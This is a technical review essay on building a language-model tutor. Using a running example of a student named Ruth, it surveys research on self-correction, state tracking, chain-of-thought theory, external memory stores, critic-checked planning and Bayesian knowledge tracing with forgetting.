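Planting a mistake in a model's reasoning gives a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows where the mistake is. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model tested, but only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested smaller models that had learned from R1's output. These models were good at recognising an irrelevant thought when asked about it, but often carried on from it when it appeared in their own working. In 28 of 30 failures the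 researchers examined, the model continued in the style of the irrelevant thought.

A more recent result casts some doubt on this view. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen) when something goes wrong with a tool they are using. Across 450 matched pairs, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often, but recovered no better. Ruth's tutor could similarly fail to notice if a search for her old lessons returned another child's.

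A reasoning model can correct itself only by adding text, but software around it can delete text and let the model try again. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) examines points where a model was about to make an error. When the model continued from there, it got the text right 33 per cent of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to 37 per cent, and deleting eight raised it to 79 per cent. The mistake usually began several tokens before the visible error.

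Deletion requires a checker to determine when to delete, and the checker's own small errors can build up too. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to writing a string of *a*'s and *b*'s, each equally likely, with a checker that slightly overrates any string ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10 per cent, each letter has a 52.4 per cent chance of being an *a*. The bias is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 it produces about 240 extra *a*'s, far more than chance would.

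Their remedy is to generate text with a random walk that sometimes adds a token and sometimes removes one. They prove that, for a broad class of checker errors, the quality of the text then doesn't fall as it gets longer. This is encouraging for tutoring systems that include a checker, though LeCun wouldn't count them as pure language models.

### Training on whole attempts

In the path-star puzzle, the model could cheat because training showed it the correct path so far. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the first step itself, and it gets no reward if that step is wrong. Writing out its reasoning before answering also lets it trace the path back from the goal, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's successful models did, and then give the path in forward order. But a model that never finds the path by luck gets no reward to learn from.

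A similar reply applies to Kambhampati, who argued that a model that spends the same time on every question can't be reasoning. A reasoning model can write more when a problem is harder. It can propose a lesson order for Ruth, identify that a percentages lesson assumes ratio, and try a different order. Kambhampati and colleagues had also made an exception for models trained on corrections, and reasoning models get something like that training from their own attempts. This explains how such a model could search for a plan, but only planning tests can show how well it plans.

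Most models still learn first by predicting the next token of existing text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out when this training makes errors grow with length. If some setting of the model's weights could reproduce the process that wrote the text, enough data brings the model close to it, however long the text is. The problem arises when no setting could. The aim is then a guarantee of the form

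*D*²(trained model) ≤ *C* × *D*²(best available model) + a term that shrinks with more data

where *D* measures how far the model's distribution of texts is from the true one. Ideally *C* would stay constant. With ordinary next-token training, it grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose the best available model has a *D* of 0.01, which can lower its score by at most 0.01 on any quality scale from 0 to 1. If *C* is 1,000 for a 1,000-token text, the guarantee for the trained model allows a *D* of 0.32, and so a loss of up to 0.32.

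Rohatgi and colleagues found a method that keeps *C* constant, so the training data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method is impractical to compute. They also proved that no training method that sums a loss over tokens can make *C* grow more slowly than the length. Other efficient methods can improve on this, but for a simplified class of models, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, those methods can't keep *C* below roughly some power of the length.

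This supports part of LeCun's worry, but the cause is different. Errors grow because the model can't represent the text it is imitating, which could happen if it learned from a year of tutoring transcripts but could read only the latest session. A larger model or a longer context window may reduce that mismatch without changing *C*. The theorem concerns learning to imitate text, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add afterwards.

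### Writing the cups down

The TC⁰ theorem covers a single pass through the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do much more if it writes intermediate steps. With *T* steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. In the proof, the transformer computes one gate at each step and writes down the result. The next step reads that result as input, so all the layers are available again.

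For the three swaps in the earlier example, with the cups labelled A to E, the written steps are:

- Start: A B C D E
- After swapping places 1 and 3: C B A D E
- After swapping places 3 and 5: C B E D A
- After swapping places 4 and 2: C D E B A

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so the work per line stays the same however many swaps there are. But the number of lines must grow with the number of swaps. If it grows only logarithmically, the theorem's advantage disappears.

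Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Those that answered at once were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among five cups, while those that wrote out each arrangement could solve it. A third group, which learned to predict the intermediate arrangements but didn't write them out before answering, also failed. The writing itself therefore probably helped, not just the extra information in training.

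What each step contains also matters. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes models that apply a series of operations to a piece of text. The models did worse when their written steps left out the remaining operations and the current input. So when Ruth's mother swaps two weeks of the lesson plan, the tutor should write out the whole new plan, not just the swap.

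Li and colleagues supplied the written steps in training, and their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can find such weights for a one-layer transformer, even on problems like the cups. But a model trained on short sequences of swaps can handle only sequences up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

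Tracking a dial with six positions is easier, and on that task the method carries over to much longer sequences. Only one turn takes the dial from 2 to 5, whereas many different rearrangements move a cup from place 2 to place 5. With the cups, more of the text therefore looks relevant, and the model's attention spreads too thinly. Huang and colleagues worked around this by repeatedly training the model on its own longer solutions, and each round doubled the length it could handle.

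Frontier models still have trouble with very long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, divides changes of state into four levels, which are easy to match to Ruth's course:

| Kind of change | In a program | In Ruth's course |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, for good | Her starting date |
| Replace | x = 4, later x = 2 | Her new goal |
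| Update from the old value | x = x + 5 | A count of her correct answers |
| Swap | x and y trade values | Two weeks trade topics |

Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. They did much worse on the other two as the sequences grew, and scored close to zero on the hardest problems. The benchmark goes up to about 64,000 changes, far more than a tutor would encounter in twelve weeks, so we can learn little about Ruth's course from the result. But it shows that current models don't have a reliable general method, even though one exists according to the theorem.

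### Looking back instead of keeping track

A transformer often doesn't need to maintain a state. It can reread its whole context, as Mozer and colleagues point out, which turns a state-tracking problem into a search. To answer "What is Ruth preparing for?" in session 30, the tutor can find her latest statement, made in session 25, instead of carrying the answer forward. It can look up her goal, her last topic and her exam date separately.

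Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found this kind of search inside three open models from 2024. The researchers used short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In another, the right answer was the first drink, tea. While a model read the first story, they replaced some of its internal numbers at the last token with those from the second story.

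When they did this in the late layers of Llama-3-70B, the answer changed to tea. In the middle layers, it changed to beer, which was wrong for both stories. In those layers the numbers must have stood for something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

This works only if the text is in the model's context. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) deals with games in which a model must keep a secret that appears nowhere in the conversation. A tutor could lose its own diagnosis for a similar reason. If it works out in session 20 that Ruth's old misconception has returned, but the software keeps only its visible reply, the tutor will have to work this out again in session 21. Written reasoning can supply the missing text, but the model still has to use it. When Mozer and colleagues tried their guessing game on the reasoning version of Gemini 3, the model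 chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. It then answered "lower" to a guess of 42, although the number was in its context.

Long contexts make the search harder. Ruth's transcripts contain many similar fraction problems, so the tutor may find the wrong one. Some questions also depend on every change, not just the latest. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers trained to follow shuffled objects combine neighbouring moves into ever larger groups, like the team that pairs up swaps. Some also learn a shortcut based on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and these models can do worse on long sequences. Which method a model learns depends largely on chance.

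### What the working costs

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only a limited amount of information can pass from the earlier text into each new token, and proves that the working a model writes for some problems must then grow at least in proportion to the input. One such problem is deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros, which is like deciding whether Ruth has got more than half her answers right. The cup theorem gave no reason to expect trouble with a count like this.

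They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, on this and two other problems. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the lists got longer. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Gemini wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to compare the ones and zeros in a list of 101, which is longer than one of Ruth's whole sessions. It was right only about three-quarters of the time on the longer lists.

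Mozer and colleagues accept that written reasoning can overcome the depth limit, but call it a poor solution for inferences that people make without thinking. A reader, for example, doesn't have to keep reminding herself how two characters in a novel are related. A tutor that has to reason in writing about everything it knows about Ruth will keep her waiting and use up its context window.

Capping the working would make replies faster. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and allowed it 50 or 100 words of visible working. It recovered only part of the lost accuracy and did worse as the inputs grew. 200 words were enough for the largest inputs on two of the three problems. A tutor with a fixed cap might therefore judge Ruth's record well in week 2 but badly in week 12, when the record is longer.

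## The view that memory and planning belong outside the model

A short program can instantly and correctly do the counting for which Gemini 2.5 Pro used thousands of tokens. People who hold the third view would have a tutor use such programs wherever it can. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this in *LLM+P*. They saw no need to train a language model to do arithmetic or planning, because calculators and planning programs already give correct answers. On this view, the model would read what Ruth writes and talk to her. A database would store her history, a search program would find the relevant parts of it, and a planner or a set of checks would manage the lesson plan.

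The outside programs can be exact, but the model usually has to decide what to write down, what to search for, and how to describe a problem to the planner. Most objections to the design concern these steps.

### From a remark to the next prompt

In session 25, Ruth types, "I'm not doing the fractions test any more. I'm doing an entrance exam and it's mostly ratio and percentages." To use this in session 30, a tutor with an external memory has to save it, reconcile it with its existing notes, retrieve it and add it to the prompt.

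A language model usually writes the memory entries. In *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the latest message and reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts the facts worth keeping. From Ruth's remark, it might extract "Ruth is preparing for an entrance exam, mostly on ratio and percentages." If it extracts nothing, the remark is lost unless the system also keeps the transcript.

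Next, the software finds the ten stored entries most similar to the new fact. The model then chooses whether to add the fact as a new entry, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. Under Mem0's instructions, which *ElasticMem* (2026) reprints, the model should do nothing if the fact is irrelevant or already stored.

Because a careless update can destroy evidence, *Uni-Mem* (2026) has a stricter rule. Each record holds one self-contained fact, and the model may update it only when new information corrects or replaces that fact. Ruth's new goal would replace her old one, but the two conversions she gets wrong in session 22 would go into a new record, alongside the record of the nine she got right in session 9. If the model merged the two records into "Ruth is unsure of mixed numbers", the tutor could no longer tell that she had forgotten something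 she once knew.

Entries also need dates, and may need more than one. *Mem-T* (2026) has fields for when the person said something, when the event began and when it ended. If Ruth says on Wednesday that she was ill last week, the tutor needs last week's dates to explain a gap in her practice. When the model updates an entry, it must keep the original dates in the text.

Deletion can mean removing an entry or only marking it as out of date. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as labelled links, such as "is preparing for" from "Ruth" to "school test". When a fact changes, the system marks the old link as invalid but keeps it, so it can still answer questions about the past.

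To search the store, most systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one for the query, *q*, and one for each entry, *m*, and scores each entry by

similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt.

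The software then assembles the prompt. Letta, a company that makes agents with memory, describes this in *Memory Blocks* as compiling the context window from the current contents of a database. Chhikara and colleagues' template lists each entry with its date and includes an instruction to prefer the most recent one if two conflict. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports an average of just under 7,000 tokens per search for the company's current version. In session 36, that would be about a thirtieth of the 210,000 tokens in Ruth's earlier transcripts.

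### Three designs for the store

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) treats the context window like a computer's working memory and external storage like its disk. The prompt contains fixed instructions, an editable block called the working context, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the prompt, a database called recall storage keeps every message, and another called archival storage keeps any other text worth saving. The model moves text in and out of its prompt by calling functions that, for example, search old messages or edit the working context.

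When the prompt fills about 70 per cent of the window, the software warns the model to save anything important. When the window is full, the software removes the oldest messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and adds their content to a running summary. With a 200,000-token window and all of Ruth's lessons in one continuous conversation, the software would warn the model in session 24 and remove messages in session 34. It would remove sessions 1 to 16 and part of 17, including her lessons on 2/5 and on mixed numbers. After that, the model would have only a summary of those lessons unless it searched for them.

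MemGPT's model has to manage its memory while it talks to the user. Letta (2025) released a successor in which a second agent edits the memory that stays in the prompt, and the agent that talks to the user can't change that memory. For Ruth, the second agent could tidy the notes between Monday's lesson and Wednesday's.

Mem0 stores short extracted facts and retrieves them by search. A-Mem, presented by Xu, Mei and colleagues in *A-MEM* (2025), stores more, using a design modelled on a card-index method of note-taking. Each note holds the original words, the time, keywords, tags, a sentence of context, an embedding and links to related notes. When a new note arrives, the software finds the most similar old ones, and a language model decides which to link. The model may also rewrite the old notes' keywords, tags and context based on the new one. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*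 (2026), the released code makes two model calls for each new memory, one to write the note and one to link it and revise the similar old notes.

Ruth's remark about the entrance exam might pass through the three designs like this:

| Design | What it stores | What becomes of the old goal | How the new goal reaches session 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | Her message in full, and an edited line in the working context: "Goal: entrance exam" | The model overwrites the line, but her older messages stay in recall storage | The working context is part of every prompt |
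| Mem0 (2025) | A one-sentence fact | The model deletes the entry that the new fact contradicts | A search has to return the fact |
| A-Mem | A note with her words, the date, keywords, tags, context and links | The old note keeps its text, but the model may revise its context | A search has to return the note or one linked to it |

MemGPT looks best for a fact like this, which the tutor needs in every lesson. But its working context has a fixed size, so it can't hold every mistake Ruth has made. Taken literally, Mem0's published algorithm removes the contradicted entry but has no step that stores the new fact. The model would have to add the entrance exam separately, or the memory would contain no goal for Ruth.

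### How a store can fail

Since April 2026, Mem0's system has only added facts, without updating or deleting old ones, so Ruth's old and new goals would both stay in the store. The company made the change after finding that overwriting an entry sometimes erased key information and that deleted entries sometimes mattered later. The system also now gives equal weight to what the assistant says, which the older version often ignored. This matters for a tutor because its own diagnoses and promises are part of the history.

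A memory store that only adds entries can still lose information, because extraction shortens what people said. In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Mem0's searches reached the right session, but the short facts it stored often lacked the details, order and context needed to answer. Some of these researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, a rival store.

The tutor may also fail to find information that is in the store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls one form of this failure "memory blindness," in which MemGPT's model may not search for an archived fact because nothing in its prompt indicates that the fact exists.

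In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated failures in writing memories from failures in searching them. They used conversations with labels showing which messages support each answer, traced those messages to the entries that six memory systems made from them, and gave a model those entries directly. If the model still couldn't answer, the system had probably lost information when it wrote the entries. If the model could answer with those entries but not after an ordinary search, the search had failed.

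Four of the six systems, including the older version of Mem0, did substantially worse than the original messages even with perfect search, so they had lost information when writing to memory. A-Mem and a system called MemoryBank nearly matched the original messages with perfect search, but scored 21 to 22 percentage points lower with their best real searches. Searching the raw transcripts left a similarly large gap.

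Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the raw history and deriving summaries or facts from it only where they measurably help. No system beat the best raw-history retrieval overall, and some took a lot of computation to build. For each history in one benchmark, A-Mem took 988 model calls and about three and a half hours, while indexing the raw transcripts took no model calls.

Better search would help too. Mem0 now searches by keywords and by the names of people and things, as well as by meaning. But in session 20, Ruth's mistake is inside a word problem about a recipe, and a search for recipes won't find session 4. A search for "adds the tops and the bottoms" would, but the tutor has to recognise the mistake before it can search for it.

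Stored entries can also go out of date. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the search more strongly. This is more likely if the store never deletes anything. Mem0's *Migrating to the New Memory Algorithm* says its search ranks current information higher, and leaves expiry dates and deletion to the developer. In the company's own tests on histories of a million tokens, the system scored 35.7 per cent on resolving contradictions, its lowest result in ten categories.

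Dating entries works well when a new fact simply replaces an old one, as with Ruth's entrance exam. It is less useful for judging what she knows. Under a rule that favors the latest entry, session 22 would mark her as unable to convert mixed numbers, despite the nine she got right earlier.

Families will sometimes want an entry deleted completely. If Ruth's mother asks the tutor to forget a remark about an illness, deleting A-Mem's note might not be enough, because the model may already have added the illness to neighbouring notes. A system that keeps raw transcripts has to delete the remark from those as well.

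### Plans that other programs check

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that models can't plan alone, but they propose a way to use them in planning, called LLM-Modulo. The model generates a candidate plan, and a set of critics checks it. Most critics are programs, each testing its own requirement. A controller gathers the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. The system releases a plan only when every critic that tests for correctness accepts it.

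Suppose Ruth's tutor proposes four sessions on percentages, then five on ratio and three of exam practice. A critic with a chart of prerequisites reports that the percentages lessons rely on ratio, which the plan teaches later. Another counts twelve sessions when only eleven remain. A third reports that the plan omits mixed numbers, which Ruth got wrong in session 22. The next prompt lists all three faults, and the model returns a plan with five sessions on ratio, then three on percentages, one on mixed numbers and two of exam practice.

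A critic can simply reject a plan, name one fault, list every fault or suggest a repair. Language models can judge matters of style, such as whether a week has enough variety, though their judgments aren't guaranteed to be correct. They can also translate a plan into the format each critic needs. People help define the rules for a subject and the goal for a particular problem, but they don't take part in the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer, as Clever Hans's trainer did.

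The guarantee comes from the critics. A sound critic never accepts a plan that breaks its rules, so a bad plan from the model wastes time but doesn't reach Ruth. The loop can still fail to find a plan, because it can only accept one that the model proposes. In tests from 2023, the loop solved 82 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 per cent of those with disguised names, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan for them.

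### Handing the problem to a planner

In the other approach, the model describes the problem and a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, does the planning. In Liu and colleagues' system, a human expert first writes a file that lists the possible actions and states what must be true before each one and what becomes true after it. For each new problem, the model writes a second file listing the objects, the starting state and the goal. The planner then finds a plan, and the model translates it back into ordinary language.

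Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem with five blocks. Working alone, it put one block on top of another that already had something on it. When they asked only for the problem file, it invented a term and omitted that one block was on the table. Given one worked example of a translation, it wrote a correct file, and the planner solved the problem at once. Across 20 such problems, the combined system succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the example and failed every time without it. GPT-4 alone found a correct plan at most 30 per cent of the time.

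A mistake in the translation gives the planner the wrong problem, and its solution may still look good. Kambhampati and colleagues object more broadly that a planner can handle only problems its formal language can express, and that its search may take too long. They find separate critics easier to combine, but accept that a planner can be far more efficient where it applies.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. Their models write both files, and a checking program's error messages guide repairs before an outside planner solves the problem. In tests they added in 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 33 per cent of disguised Blocksworld problems alone and all of them with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent either way. The planner helped neither model on trip planning, which mostly means fitting visits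 and flights into fixed dates. GPT-5.4 solved 5 per cent alone and 3 per cent with the planner, and Gemini solved 98 per cent both times.

So the benefit depends on the model as well as the task. Fitting Ruth's lessons into eleven sessions involves both ordering them and working around fixed dates, so we can't tell from these results how much a planner would help.

The result of a lesson is also less certain than the result of moving a block. The action file might list equivalent fractions as a prerequisite for "teach ratio" and Ruth knowing ratio as the result. A classical planner treats that result as certain, but one lesson may not be enough for Ruth, so the tutor would have to check what she had learned and plan again after each session.

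### Reading events and combining them separately

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, November 2026) applies the same division of labour to state tracking, using an "exact-state layer". The language model reads each event and outputs what changed, and a separate component called a register combines the changes in order.

One test is a version of the cup problem in which five people each start in a room, and up to 1,000 lines of text describe which two swap next. The model reads 50 lines at a time and lists the pairs that swap. Five people can be arranged in 120 ways, so the register numbers each arrangement and looks up the result of every change in a table of 120 rows and 120 columns. The register uses only whole numbers, so rounding errors can't build up.

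On five documents of 1,000 swaps, three of ten models got every final arrangement right by reasoning alone. With the register, all seven models that Lee tested both ways got every arrangement right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded by both methods, but the register cut its typical time from 136 seconds to 10 and its average cost from 33 cents to 15.

Lee also tried the benchmark where frontier models had scored close to zero on the hardest problems. On 30 of its problems with swapped values, each about 32,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Sol solved none on its own and all 30 with the register. When it could write and run its own program instead, it solved 27, so a tutor with a code tool might not need the register.

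The register can't repair a misreading, so LeCun's formula fits this case well, with *e* as the chance of misreading an event. In one document of 43,687 events, a small model misread event 278, and all 43,410 arrangements from that point on were wrong. But the small model's *e* was tiny. In a later test, it read every event correctly in 472 of 473 documents of about that length.

When the model's reading is uncertain, the register can mark its result as provisional or keep several possible arrangements until later evidence rules some out. Lee replayed 24 misreadings with the second method, and the system never presented a wrong arrangement as certain. But in the long documents, it had no certain answer at at least 74 per cent of positions. A tutor could often resolve such doubts by asking Ruth.

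The layer works much less well on ordinary conversation. On 150 questions about people's changing circumstances, GPT-6.1 Terra answered 94.7 per cent correctly alone and 86.0 per cent with the register. Lee also trained a small model to read comments in software projects, such as "moving this to the next release", and infer the exact change in the project's records. It was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 per cent for guessing from how common each value was. Ruth's "I think I get it now" is at least as vague as those comments. For changes in a fixed format, a simple text-matching program solved all 15 of Lee's room documents without a language model. The layer could therefore track a timetable that Ruth's mother changes by message, but not what Ruth knows.

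### Decisions that no program can check

Critics depend on formal tests too, and many teaching decisions don't have one. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar point about essay writing, which has no formal measure of quality and so no good way to tell whether a model's criticism helped. A program can check Ruth's arithmetic, the order of her topics and the number of sessions left, but not whether, in session 20, she needs a reminder, a drawing of the recipe or another minute to find the mistake herself. A language model could judge that, but the tutor would then be relying on the kind of judgement the critics were supposed to check.

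Kambhampati and colleagues reply that partial checks are still useful. They compare their design to planning a NASA mission, where each specialist or program checks the plan only for problems in its own area. A tutor could work the same way, with programs checking time and prerequisites and a teacher reviewing the rest. The prerequisite check would at least prevent the tutor from teaching percentages before ratio.

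Even a check with a clear rule can go wrong if its information is out of date. If the prerequisites critic still lists mixed numbers as mastered because of session 9, it will accept a plan that never returns to them, and that plan will satisfy every rule. To catch the problem, the tutor needs a current estimate of what Ruth knows, which the critic can't supply.

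## Keeping a separate learner record and lesson plan

Ruth's transcripts contain every answer she typed but no statement of what she knows, so the tutor can't find that by searching them. When she gets nine of ten conversions right in session 9, the tutor must infer her skill from those ten answers. She may have guessed one or copied the method from the problem above it. Her skill can also change on days with no transcript, for instance if a teacher at school explains mixed numbers between Wednesday and Friday.

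An ordinary memory store can hold a learner's exam goal as a dated fact. But the tutor also needs an estimate of how well she knows each skill, which it revises after every answer and every gap in practice.

### Inferring mastery from answers

The best-known method for this is Bayesian knowledge tracing. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes its use in a system that taught college students to program. The method treats each skill as either known or unknown to the student and keeps an estimate of the probability that she knows it. The calculation needs four numbers per skill, defined in *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000). The values in the last column are invented for Ruth.

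| Number | Meaning | Mixed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, *p* | Chance that she knows the skill before she practises it | 0.30 |
| Learning, *t* | Chance that an attempt teaches her the skill if she doesn't know it | 0.10 |
| Slip, *s* | Chance of a wrong answer although she knows the skill | 0.10 |
| Guess, *g* | Chance of a right answer although she doesn't | 0.20 |

Of 1,000 children who start like Ruth, 300 would know how to convert mixed numbers, and 270 of those would get the first problem right. Another 140 of the 700 who don't know how would get it right by guessing. If Ruth gets it right, she is like one of these 410 children, of whom 270, or 66 per cent, already knew the skill. The attempt then teaches the skill to a tenth of the 140 guessers, or 14 children, so the new estimate that Ruth knows it is 284 out of 410, or 69 per cent.

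Now she gets the second problem wrong. Among the 410 children, about 28 of the 284 who know the skill would slip, and about 101 of the 126 who don't would fail to guess the answer. So 28 of the 129 children who get the problem wrong, or 22 per cent, know the skill. A tenth of the rest learn it from the attempt, which brings the estimate to 0.30, almost exactly where it began.

In general, the tutor first applies Bayes' theorem to the answer:

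P(known | right) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

P(known | wrong) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

Then it adds the chance that she has just learned the skill:

new *p* = P(known | answer) + [1 − P(known | answer)] × *t*

Before that last step, each right answer multiplies the odds that Ruth knows the skill by (1 − *s*)/*g*, here 4.5, and each wrong answer divides them by (1 − *g*)/*s*, here 8. A wrong answer changes the odds more than a right one because, with these values, slips are rarer than lucky guesses.

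Suppose those were the first two of Ruth's ten problems in session 9, and she got the other eight right. The estimate passes 0.95 at the fifth problem and reaches 0.99999 by the tenth. Corbett's tutors treat 0.95 as mastery, and a student moves on once she reaches it for every skill in the section.

Developers find the four numbers by fitting the model to earlier students' answers. In Corbett and Anderson's study, 25 students worked through the first part of a programming course. Across 203 exercise steps, the model's predicted accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the students' actual accuracy, which is good but leaves a lot unexplained.

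Badly chosen numbers can make the method behave absurdly. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* works out a range of values in which the method behaves as intended. If slip and guess add up to more than 1, a right answer lowers the estimate. Even sensible numbers have odd effects. With Ruth's numbers, the estimate never falls below about 0.11, however many problems she gets wrong, because the model includes a chance that she learns the skill on any attempt.

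### Forgetting and reviews

The basic method does not allow for forgetting, so a skill can go from unknown to known but never back. This does little harm within a lesson but gives bad results over Ruth's twelve weeks. When she gets two conversions wrong in session 22, her estimate falls only from 0.99999 to 0.9997. The model gives a probability close to 1 that she knew the skill in session 9, so her mistakes can count only as slips. She would have to get five problems in a row wrong before the estimate fell below 0.95.

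One simple repair is to multiply the estimate by a forgetting curve:

recall = 2^(−*d*/*h*)

Here *d* is the number of days since she last practised, and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes her chance of remembering to halve. With a half-life of 7 days, a skill she last practised 11 days ago has a recall of 2^(−11/7), or about 0.34. If her estimate was 0.69 when she stopped practising, it is now 0.23. Session 22 comes 31 days after session 9, which gives a recall of about 0.05, so the tutor would expect her to make mistakes.

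The learner record should keep the mastery estimate and recall as separate numbers, because their product doesn't show why a score is low. A child who never learned mixed numbers could also have a score of 0.05. That child needs a first lesson, while Ruth probably needs only a reminder.

Ruth's predicted recall depends heavily on the half-life. If it were 30 days instead of 7, her recall in session 22 would be 0.49. Two wrong answers aren't enough to tell which half-life is right for her, so a tutor has to start each new student with a half-life estimated from other people.

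The same curve can schedule reviews. If the tutor wants Ruth to practise again when her recall falls to *r*, the review is due after

*d* = *h* × log₂(1/*r*)

days. With a half-life of 7 days and a target of 70 per cent, the first review is due after 3.6 days. Suppose that each successful review doubles the half-life. The second review then comes about 7 days after the first, and the third about 14 days after the second. All three would be over by the 25th day after session 9, and on the day of session 22 her estimated recall would be 0.93 instead of 0.05. If she failed one of them, the tutor would discover the problem weeks earlier.

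### Joining the record to a language model

Corbett's tutors could detect a wrong step, but they generally didn't try to diagnose misconceptions, so they would treat Ruth's answer of 2/5 the same way as a typing mistake. A language model can identify from her working that she added the numerators and the denominators. Several recent systems therefore calculate mastery with a separate program and use a language model to interpret the student's work and talk to the student. One of them, CogGen, uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, according to Adak and colleagues.

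Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude*, built a mathematics tutor called TASA that makes forgetting part of the student's profile. It keeps descriptions of her strengths and weaknesses, along with dated notes on events, such as "Incorrectly added 1/4+1/4 as 2/8 in Q15". When she writes a message, the software retrieves the three most relevant entries of each kind. A neural network trained on students' answers estimates her mastery *m* of the skill, and a formula turns this into a forgetting score:

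*F* = 1 − *m* × e^(−*d*/*S*)

This is the half-life curve in another notation, where a memory strength *S* of 10.1 days is the same as a half-life of 7 days. A language model then rewrites the retrieved entries to fit the score. For example, it might change "Ruth converts mixed numbers well" to "Ruth converted mixed numbers well a month ago and probably needs a review." The tutor uses the rewritten entries to write its feedback and the next question.

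To save computation, though, TASA replaces the formula with an approximation:

*F* ≈ (1 − *m*) × *d*/(*d* + *τ*)

If Ruth's mastery was 0.95 and she hasn't practised for 31 days, the first formula gives a forgetting score of 0.96, while the second gives 0.04 if *τ* is also 10.1 days. When mastery is 1, the second gives zero however much time passes. The second formula therefore fails when a tutor most needs the score, when a student has forgotten something they once knew well. The language model also receives the number of days since the student last practised, and may draw a better conclusion from that.

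Wu and colleagues started with real answer records from four sets of mathematics students, the largest of which had 4,918. In the tests, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, simulated each student, and no real students took part. It answered questions before and after ten exchanges with the tutor. The score was the share of the possible improvement achieved, so going from 40 per cent correct to 70 per cent counts as a gain of 50 per cent.

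TASA produced the largest gain in ten of twelve comparisons with four other tutors, and the second largest in the other two. When Llama 3.1 8B did the tutoring, the gains were between 54 and 62 per cent, and removing the forgetting score lowered them by 4 to 9 points. Replacing the neural network that estimated mastery with the student's share of right answers lowered the average gain from 57.6 to 46.6 per cent. With one of the other knowledge-tracing models, the average gain was lower still, at 43.2 per cent.

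These results show that the forgetting score changes the tutor's behaviour in a way that a simulated student responds to. But the student was GPT-4o-mini, playing a role based on a profile and a learning history. It hadn't learned fractions and then forgotten them over a month, so children who have may respond differently.

*IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) addresses another problem, that several programs may try to change the same record. Its programming tutor has six agents, which assess the student's code, estimate her mastery, give hints, choose problems, schedule reviews and monitor her motivation. All six can read a shared learner state and propose changes to it, but only a seventh program, the orchestrator, can write to it. The orchestrator checks the proposals and saves them together as a new version. Without this rule, one agent could record Ruth's mistakes in session 22 while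 another, working from an older copy, marked mixed numbers as mastered.

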